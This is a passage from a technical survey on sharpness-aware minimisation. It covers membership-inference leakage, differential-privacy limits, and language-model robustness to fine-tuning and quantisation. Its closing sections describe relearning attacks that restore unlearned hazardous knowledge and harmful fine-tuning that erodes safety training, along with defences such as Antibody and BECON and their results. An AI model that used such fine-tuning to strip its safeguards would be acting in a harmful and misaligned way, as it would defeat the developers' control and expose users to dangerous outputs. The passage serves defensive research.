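| CIFAR-100 | 67.7%, 69.1% | 82.9%, 84.1% | 27.0%, 31.0% |
| Purchase100 | 76.5%, 77.4% | 62.6%, 63.4% | 1.4%, 1.6% |
| Texas100 | 46.9%, 49.2% | 71.3%, 72.0% | 6.9%, 8.2% |

On CIFAR-10, 25,000 images were in the training set (members) and 25,000 were not. With 25 false positives, the attack identified about 2,200 members when the model was trained with SGD and 3,125 when it was trained with SAM.

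Such an attack is less reliable when few of the records checked are members, as *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) points out for attacks on private models. At the same rates, if only 1% of the records checked were members, an attacker's claim that a record is a member would be correct 47% of the time with SGD and 56% with SAM.

The CIFAR-10 results also show that the generalisation gap is a poor guide to how well stronger attacks work. If both networks fitted their training images perfectly, the simple attack in the theorem would have an advantage of 7.7% against SGD and 6.9% against SAM. LiRA's advantage was 28.4% against SGD and 33.4% against SAM. SAM reduces leakage from the accuracy gap but increases leakage from differences in confidence.

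Threshold attacks gave similar results on five data sets. The largest difference was on EyePacs, a set of retinal photographs, where the confidence attack's accuracy rose from 73.4% with SGD to 77.1% with SAM. The few exceptions were small. On Texas100, the attack that uses a neural network was 59.8% accurate against SGD and 59.6% against SAM. RMIA, a second shadow-model attack, found 2.9% of Texas100 members with SGD and 2.8% with SAM at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An offline version of LiRA, which uses only shadow models trained without the record being tested, found 0.1% of Purchase100 members with either optimiser.

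Kim and colleagues also tried an optimiser that deliberately seeks sharp minima. On CIFAR-100 its Hessian trace was 1,557, compared with 308 for SGD and 84 for SAM, and the confidence attack's accuracy was 59.7%, 77.2% and 79.1% respectively. This ordering suggests that flatness itself increases leakage, but the sharp optimiser minimises

L(w) − β × max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v)

with β = 0.68 (here a weight, not the smoothness constant). To first order, this is 0.32 L(w) − 0.68ρ‖g‖. The objective gives the network much less reason to fit its training images and rewards it for keeping a long gradient, so members may simply get lower confidence. That would weaken the attack whatever the sharpness.

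### Memorisation of rare examples

To explain the extra leakage, Kim and colleagues used two scores from earlier work by Feldman and Zhang. The memorisation score of a training example is

Pr[correct on the example, trained with it] − Pr[correct on the example, trained without it]

where the probabilities are over repeated training runs. A typical picture of a tiger scores near 0, because the other tigers are enough to teach the network its label. A wrongly labelled picture can score near 1. A white tiger might fall in between, at 0.55 for example, if networks classify it correctly in 95% of runs with it and 40% without it. The influence score is the same difference measured on a test example, so it shows how much one training picture helps the network classify another.

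On CIFAR-100, fewer examples had memorisation scores near zero under SAM than under SGD, and more had scores across the rest of the range. The increase was not concentrated among the highest scores, which fits SAM's resistance to fitting wrong labels. Among the tiger pictures, SAM memorised more close-ups of heads and more pictures showing tigers in water or several tigers together. Training pictures with memorisation scores of about 0.6 to 0.85 also influenced test predictions more under SAM.

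Kim and colleagues grouped the test images by how evenly the training images influenced them. SAM's gain in test accuracy came from the images that depended on a few unusual training images, where it did much better than SGD. SGD was very slightly ahead on the 2,153 test images that no single training image influenced. On this account, SAM learns rare patterns that SGD neglects, and it has to learn them from a few examples, which makes those examples easier to identify as training data.

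The evidence for higher memorisation with SAM has a problem. Averaged over the training set, the first term of the score is the training accuracy, and the second is approximately the accuracy on unseen examples, so the average memorisation score is approximately the generalisation gap. If SAM and SGD both fit the training data, the method with the higher test accuracy must have the lower average score. SAM could have both higher scores and higher test accuracy only if it also fitted the training images better, or if the two sets of scores came from different set-ups. The set-ups may have differed, because Kim and colleagues compared their SAM networks with published SGD scores instead of retraining the SGD networks. SAM may still memorise different examples, even if it does not memorise more on average.

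### Less variation on unseen examples

The other part of the explanation, which does not depend on the published scores, is that SGD gave extreme confidence to more unseen images than SAM did, whether it classified them correctly or not. The confidence attack, with a cut-off of about 0.92, wrongly classifies as members all non-members with higher confidence, so SGD's overconfidence makes the real members harder to identify. SAM's outputs on unseen examples vary less, which makes members easier to distinguish from non-members.

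Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model with more weights than training examples. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and the model fits every label exactly. Many weight vectors do so, and the proof assumes that training picks the one that minimises

wᵀGw, subject to Xw = y

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y lists their labels. SGD has G = I, which gives the shortest vector. To represent SAM, they use G = I + γΣ with a small positive γ, because Σ is the Hessian of the squared loss on new data.

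On a member, the model's output equals the label for any G. On a non-member, it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. As γ rises from zero, this variance changes at the rate

−2‖(I − P)Σw‖²

where P projects onto the space spanned by the training inputs. The variance therefore falls unless Σw lies entirely in that space. The attack finds the same members at each cut-off and accuses fewer non-members.

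For example, consider a model with two weights, one training input (1, 1) with label 1, and features with variances 4 and 1. The shortest solution is (0.5, 0.5), and its outputs on new inputs have variance 1.25. With γ = 1, the solution is (0.29, 0.71) and the output variance is 0.84. Both solutions output 1 for the training input. An attacker who guesses that every input with an output of size 1 or more was in the training set would be wrong about 37% of non-members with the first solution and 27% with the second.

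The proof assumes that the part of Σw outside the training space does not vanish and that the length of the SGD solution stays bounded. Both assumptions are reasonable when there are many more weights than examples. The choice of G is much harder to defend. In a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian is the same at every w, so all the exact solutions are equally flat. SAM's gradients, like SGD's, are combinations of the training inputs, so in the example they are always multiples of (1, 1). Starting from zero, SAM therefore approaches the same solution as SGD, (0.5, 0.5), apart from its small bounce. The theorem shows that lower variance on non-members helps an attacker, but not that SAM produces it.

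The theorem differs from the experiments in two further ways. The theorem holds the outputs on members fixed, whereas in a deep network SAM can lower the confidence on members too. LiRA depends on how one record's score varies between networks, whereas the theorem concerns how one network's outputs vary between records. The corollary for such attacks assumes that SAM reduces each record's variation between networks. The experimental evidence for the leakage is therefore stronger than the theoretical evidence for its cause.

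### Results that conflict

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and ran LiRA with 20 shadow models. They called an example highly vulnerable if the attack identified it as training data for at least two thirds of the networks trained on it and for less than a third of the others. The share of examples that moved from low to high vulnerability between checkpoints peaked at 2.7% with SGD and 0.9% with SAM. At the end of training, the SAM networks had fewer highly vulnerable examples than the SGD networks.

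This measurement is much coarser because, with 20 networks, each example is a member in about ten, so its rates can change only in steps of about 10 percentage points. The experiment does not test false-positive rates near 0.1%. The result may also depend on the training settings. With the same type of network and data but a different optimiser, AdamW, and 400 epochs, the peak was over 13%, although Chen and colleagues describe AdamW's effect as similar to SGD's.

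An earlier paper by Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum, *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, suggests that whether SAM leaks more than SGD depends on when training stops. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on half of CIFAR-100 and attacked it after each of 15 epochs. At the last epoch, SAM leaked more than SGD. But over the whole run, SAM offered the best combinations of accuracy and privacy, so someone willing to stop early could get the same accuracy with less leakage. They used threshold and neural-network attacks, which are weaker than LiRA. Repeating the LiRA experiment with SAM and SGD networks of equal test accuracy would show whether this advantage holds against a stronger attack.

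Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, report that SAM improves resistance to membership inference, but their attacks target records that someone has tried to remove from a trained network. Low leakage in their tests therefore means that the removal worked. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, study a more serious leak, the reconstruction of training images from the weights, and find that this leak depends on whether the network is trained with SGD, Adam or Muon.

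### A formal guarantee and measured leakage

The higher leakage does not undermine the private methods in the previous two sections, because the networks that Kim and colleagues attacked had no privacy guarantee. Differential privacy limits every membership attack, and the limit follows directly from the definition. Let S be the set of trained networks for which the attacker would call a given record a member. The probability of S is the true-positive rate if the record was in the training data and the false-positive rate if it was not. Therefore

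true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the networks outside S gives a second inequality. Together they limit what any attacker can achieve, here with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| ε | Most true positives at 0.1% false positives | Highest attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

The inequality does not depend on the optimiser, so DP-SGD and DP-SAT have the same limits at the same ε, even if one finds flatter minima. One may still leak more than the other within those limits, and a SAM-like step could increase leakage there too.

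The inequality also gives a lower limit on ε from an attack's measured success. A true-positive rate of 12.5% at 0.1% false positives rules out any ε below about 4.8, and SGD's 8.8% rules out any below about 4.5. A stronger attack could raise these limits.

Measured leakage is often far below what the guarantee allows. *DIME* (2026) reports attacks on image-generating networks trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. With DP-SGD, every attack fell to near chance at ε = 1, 4 and 10, although a guarantee at ε = 10 rules out almost nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that one reason is that the guarantee covers an attacker who knows every training record except one, and real attackers know much less. In their own CIFAR-100 tests, a little noise kept the attacker's error above 40%, close to the 50% of random guessing, although the formal ε was about 186,000. That result applies only to the attacks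 they tried, whereas a small ε also limits attacks not yet invented.

Liu and colleagues also attacked networks trained with both SAM and differential privacy, on CIFAR-10 at a stated ε of 3. SAM with clipping but no noise gave a better trade-off between accuracy and measured privacy than DP-SAM or DP-SGD, if one could choose when to stop training. Their DP-SAM adds noise only after the ascent step, so the stated ε is valid only if each example has its own perturbation, as in BAM. Their description leaves this unclear. Running LiRA on DP-SGD and DP-SAT networks with the same privacy budget and test accuracy would show whether SAM's extra leakage persists under differential privacy.

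## Language models and robustness to later changes in the weights

After training a network, developers often fine-tune it for a new task or round its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Either change can damage what the network has already learned. SAM trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights move slightly, so later changes to the weights should do less damage. This argument for flatness is more direct than the one about test accuracy, because it doesn't depend on any link between flatness and performance on new data.

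### What a change in the weights costs

Let Δ be the later change and H the Hessian of the original training loss. To second order,

L(w + Δ) − L(w) ≈ ∇L(w)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

After long training the gradient is usually small, which leaves

½‖Δ‖²κ, where κ = ΔᵀHΔ/‖Δ‖²

Here κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Doubling the size of the change quadruples the damage, and halving κ halves the damage.

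The top eigenvalue gives only the worst case. In the two-weight network, adding 0.1 to one of the weights raises the loss by these amounts:

| Change | At (1, 1), top eigenvalue 4 | At (2, 0.5), top eigenvalue 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| x rises by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| y rises by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

If the later change affects only x, the minimum with the larger top eigenvalue loses less.

The direction of a change in the weights matters far more in a large network. In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 24 million weights, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. Its Hessian had a top eigenvalue of 10.6 and a trace of about 4,900. By the formula, a change of length 0.1 along the top eigenvector would raise the loss by about 0.05. A random change of the same length would raise it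 by about 0.000001 on average, because the average curvature is the trace divided by the number of weights.

Fine-tuning presumably falls between these extremes. Developers seldom know during the original training which direction fine-tuning will move the weights, so lowering the trace is a better general precaution than lowering the top eigenvalue.

### Why SAM had done little for pretraining

SAM's early successes with language models came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) fine-tuned four sizes of Google's T5 model, from 77 million to 3 billion weights. SAM raised the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. On a trivia test,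 it raised the 250-million-weight model's share of exactly correct answers from 15.3% to 17.4%. The relative gains were often largest with about a fifth of the training data. Bahri and colleagues computed the ascent gradient on a quarter of each batch, so SAM took only about 25% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. They ran each experiment once and chose the best checkpoint for each task, so the smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement.

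Singh and colleagues found that in pretraining, SAM ended with a slightly higher loss on new text than AdamW, despite using twice the computation. This may be partly because they trained their models on each piece of text only once, which left little overfitting for SAM to reduce.

Singh and colleagues trace the failure to the way SAM lowers sharpness. Like Baek and colleagues, they split the gradient into the slope of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and the Jacobian, and SAM can shrink either factor. Suppose a model gives one word probability p and the only alternative 1 − p. The curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their scores is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The fall is the same whether the favoured word is right or wrong, so a model can reduce its sharpness by becoming overconfident. In image transformers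 the two factors contributed about equally to SAM's sharpness penalty for most of training, whereas in language models nearly all of the penalty came from the slope with respect to the outputs.

Their remedy, Functional-SAM, uses the perturbed weights only for the Jacobian. Baek and colleagues' Jacobian hybrid, which kept almost all of SAM's gain with wrong labels, does the same. Singh and colleagues also rescale the perturbation of each weight with the statistics that AdamW already keeps. These are their results for the 24-million-weight model:

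| Method | Loss on new text | Top eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| SAM, rescaled | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Functional-SAM, rescaled | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM had the lowest top eigenvalue but the highest loss. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, SAM's loss stopped being a valid number, while rescaled Functional-SAM reached a loss of 2.61 and AdamW 2.63.

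Functional-SAM also computes two gradients per step, and AdamW got no extra training in these comparisons to make up for this. For a model with 118 million weights, Functional-SAM's loss was 0.03 lower than AdamW's on the shorter of two training schedules. The longer schedule used at least 80% more text and lowered AdamW's loss by 0.16. If the only aim is a low loss on new text, the extra computation is probably better used to train on more text.

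### Pretraining for what comes afterwards

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) judged pretraining by how much knowledge a model retains after later changes to its weights. They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using AdamW or SAM with ρ = 0.05. They then fine-tuned them on five data sets covering code, mathematics, instructions and music.

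Forgetting here means the rise in loss on pretraining text. A model that hardly changes during fine-tuning will forget little but also learn little, so Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and compared forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss.

The difference was clearest in the 60-million-weight model with the most pretraining. After fine-tuning on code, its loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 if it had been pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM, a reduction of 80%. A rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the correct next token 39% less probability than before, while a rise of 0.1 means 10% less. SAM also did better on the other data sets and at the other model sizes. Its advantage was smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions, probably because those instructions resemble the pretraining text. SAM did better even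 though its loss before fine-tuning was similar to AdamW's or worse.

SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, because AdamW's models became more fragile with longer training. SAM's models forgot less than AdamW's even at the same pretraining loss, so slower learning alone does not explain the advantage. The usual objection to SAM is that it needs about twice as much compute per step. Using that compute to train AdamW on twice as many tokens would improve the model before fine-tuning but could make it forget more afterwards.

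The SAM models also lost less when Watts and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights or rounded them to 4 bits, a form of quantisation that leaves 16 possible values for each stored number. For the 60-million-weight model with 24 billion tokens of pretraining, rounding raised the loss by 0.14 after AdamW and 0.08 after SAM. With much more pretraining, the rise after AdamW was two to three times as large as after SAM. If the rounding errors of different weights are roughly independent, the expected damage is

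½ Σ HᵢᵢΔᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the error in weight i. The diagonal entries Hᵢᵢ add up to the trace, so the top eigenvalue has no special importance here either.

### Larger learning rates and shorter annealing

Like SAM, a large learning rate can provide these benefits, because it keeps the weights out of the steepest regions, where gradient descent would be unstable. Training usually ends with annealing, when the learning rate falls and the weights can settle into steeper regions.

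Watts and colleagues varied the peak learning rate and the annealing period while pretraining the 60-million-weight model with AdamW on 192 billion tokens. Larger peak learning rates reduced forgetting on code at equal fine-tuning loss, even when those rates made the pretrained model worse. Damage from 4-bit rounding also kept falling up to the largest rate they tried, 0.003, which was ten times the best rate for the pretrained model. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

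Unlike SAM, a larger learning rate and a shorter annealing period don't require a second gradient. Watts and colleagues compared each of these changes with standard training, but they compared SAM with AdamW at the learning rate that was best for pretraining loss, so it is unclear how much of SAM's advantage would remain if AdamW used both changes. Researchers should make that comparison before using SAM throughout pretraining.

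Using SAM only during annealing takes less computation than using it throughout training. In the 60-million-weight model, using it for the last 10% of training kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. Using SAM late in training also worked well for image classifiers.

### A short SAM phase in OLMo-2-1B

Watts and colleagues tested this option on OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its training for 50 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The SAM phase covered just over 1% of all the tokens, so calculating a second gradient at each SAM step added about 1% to the total computation.

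They measured forgetting in this model as the drop in its average score on ten standard tests. Before any further change, the AdamW version scored 43.2 and the SAM version 42.9. After fine-tuning to the same loss, SAM had reduced forgetting by 31% on MetaMath, 22% on StackMathQA (both sets of mathematical problems) and 35% on Tülu-3. It brought no improvement on MusicPile, a collection of texts about music. (One passage in the paper counts all four as gains, but the conclusion excludes MusicPile.)

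The failure is surprising because, in the small models, MusicPile had shown one of the largest gains and Tülu-3 the smallest. The small-model results therefore didn't predict which kinds of fine-tuning would benefit in the larger model. The reason is unclear because the two sets of experiments differ in model size, how long SAM ran and how forgetting was measured.

Rounding the larger model to 4 bits cost the AdamW version 4.3 points and the SAM version 2.6, measured from the same starting score of 43.2. That is the 40% reduction that Watts and colleagues report, but most of it comes from one test, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

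| | AdamW, original | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, original | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine tests | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

Without GSM8K, the reduction is about 17%. The mathematics result may still matter, because small errors can accumulate in a problem that takes several steps. But it comes from one pair of trained models and one rounding method, so it needs repeating.

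### How well curvature explains the result

Watts and colleagues checked the second-order estimate on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. They calculated ½ΔᵀHΔ from the actual change in the weights, Δ, and compared the prediction with the measured loss. The estimate was usually too high. It was close when fine-tuning used a small learning rate or followed a short pretraining run, and poor after long pretraining with AdamW.

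The curvature along the fine-tuning direction was lower in the SAM models and rose more slowly as pretraining continued. This supports the flatness explanation, but the estimate is least accurate for the AdamW models with the most pretraining, where SAM's advantage is largest. For those models, it gives the correct direction of the effect but overstates its size. Fine-tuning also takes a different path from each starting model, so the measured curvature depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the pretrained model.

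Singh and colleagues' distinction between good and spurious sharpness reduction may matter less for robustness to later weight changes. Overconfidence doesn't improve predictions on new text, but any fall in curvature along the direction of a later change should protect the model if that change is small enough. Functional-SAM lowered the trace further than SAM did, and its models also degraded more gracefully than AdamW's when Singh and colleagues set some of the weights to zero. A forgetting test with Functional-SAM would show whether the type of sharpness reduction matters.

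### Making unlearning last

Fine-tuning can also undo changes that a developer wants to keep. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as dangerous biology or the text of a copyrighted book. In a relearning attack, a little fine-tuning on the removed material often brings the knowledge back.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to the forget loss, which is low when the model no longer has the unwanted knowledge. The ascent step raises this loss, so it moves the weights in the direction that restores the knowledge fastest. The descent step then trains the model to keep the loss low at those shifted weights too. The defender can therefore approximate the direction of later fine-tuning, which is unknown in ordinary pretraining.

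The test of the method used a 7-billion-weight model and multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The score is the share of wrong answers, so a higher score is better for the defender. Guessing among the four options would give 0.75. NPO is a standard unlearning method.

| Later fine-tuning on the removed material | NPO | NPO with SAM | NPO with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
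| 20 examples, once | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 20 examples, three times | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 60 examples, once | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A score of 0.37 is close to the model's score before unlearning. SAM preserved most of the unlearning effect against the weakest attack, but only about a fifth against the attack with 60 examples. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 0.44 with NPO to 0.42 with SAM. Averaging the weights over training did almost as well against the weakest attack and raised general accuracy to 0.46, but it protected much less against repeated fine-tuning.

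The radius again has to suit the task. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01, and found that 0.001 gave little protection while 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), whose method smooths the model's internal representations as well as its weights, also warns that training can flatten the loss too far.

Flatness is only part of what makes unlearning stable. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared image networks trained with SAM to networks that had "grokked", or begun to generalise only long after fitting their training data. SAM made unlearning more stable than in networks that had not yet grokked, but the grokked networks did better still. The paper attributes the rest of their advantage to internal representations that keep different concepts further apart.

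### Making safety training last

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken it in a similar way. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data faces this problem if some of that data is harmful. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, add a penalty during safety training on

L_harm(w) − min over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_harm(w + v)

where L_harm is the loss on harmful answers, which should stay high. The penalty is the largest fall in that loss within distance ρ, and one step down its gradient approximates it. To first order it equals ρ‖∇L_harm‖, so "flat" here means that the harmful loss has little slope. When a batch mixes harmless and harmful examples, the harmless ones should then dominate the update.

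Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, developed a second defence, BECON, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. It combines a similar slope penalty with a term that increases the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the harmful loss. If those curvatures are 100 and 1, gradient descent needs a learning rate below 0.02 to remain stable, so it makes slow progress in the low-curvature direction. BECON therefore makes the harmful loss steeper in some directions, whereas SAM is meant to flatten the training loss.

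The two papers share a test in which Llama-2-7B trains on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. The figures are the share of answers to malicious prompts that an automatic moderator flagged after fine-tuning:

| Safety training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% |
| With Antibody's slope penalty only | 13.0% |
| Complete Antibody | 1.2% |
| With BECON's curvature term only | 20.1% |
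| With BECON's slope penalty only | 10.4% |
| Complete BECON | 3.7% |

The slope penalty roughly halves the harmful answers in both cases, and the curvature term has little effect without it. Much of Antibody's remaining gain comes from giving suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning, which only the company running the fine-tuning can do. Antibody was also much weaker on a set of general instructions, where 24% of its answers were harmful after a longer fine-tuning run.

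Models whose weights anyone can download are harder to protect, because the developer has no control over later training. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a model protected with BECON on harmful examples alone, 1% of its answers were harmful after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Two earlier defences ended at a similar level. Protection also lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. Their theory assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that each training step uses the full data set, so it gives no guarantee for a real language model.
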